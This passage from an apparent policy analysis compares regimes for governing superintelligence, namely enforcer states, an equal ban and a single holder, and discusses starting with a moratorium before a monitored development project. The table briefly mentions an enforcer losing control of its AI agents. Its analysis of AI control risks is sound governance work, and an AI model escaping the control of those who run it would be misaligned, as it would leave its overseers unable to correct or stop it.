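| Defensive capacity | Potentially high, if the enforcers choose to help | Moderate: repaired software, confined research, sanctions and conventional force | Potentially high, but only if members give the holder a defensive role |
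| Ease of inspection | Easier for excluded states, hard for the holders | Hard: every country's large computers need monitoring | Easier if the holder has a long lead; otherwise close to an equal ban |
| Cost of failure | An enforcer abuses its agents, loses control of them or fights another enforcer | A successful violator may face no comparable agent | Whoever captures the institution has no rival; an accident there may leave no other defender |

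Governments could also adopt an equal ban first and create a single holder later. Miotti would have an international agency study how to control powerful AI and lift the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. Scher and colleagues list a cautious, globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for relaxing the MIRI draft's restrictions. Starting with a ban would give countries time to design that project before anyone had a superintelligence, but they would still argue over who controls the project. If the MIRI draft's council were still in charge when development resumed, two governments would decide how to use the world's only superintelligence.
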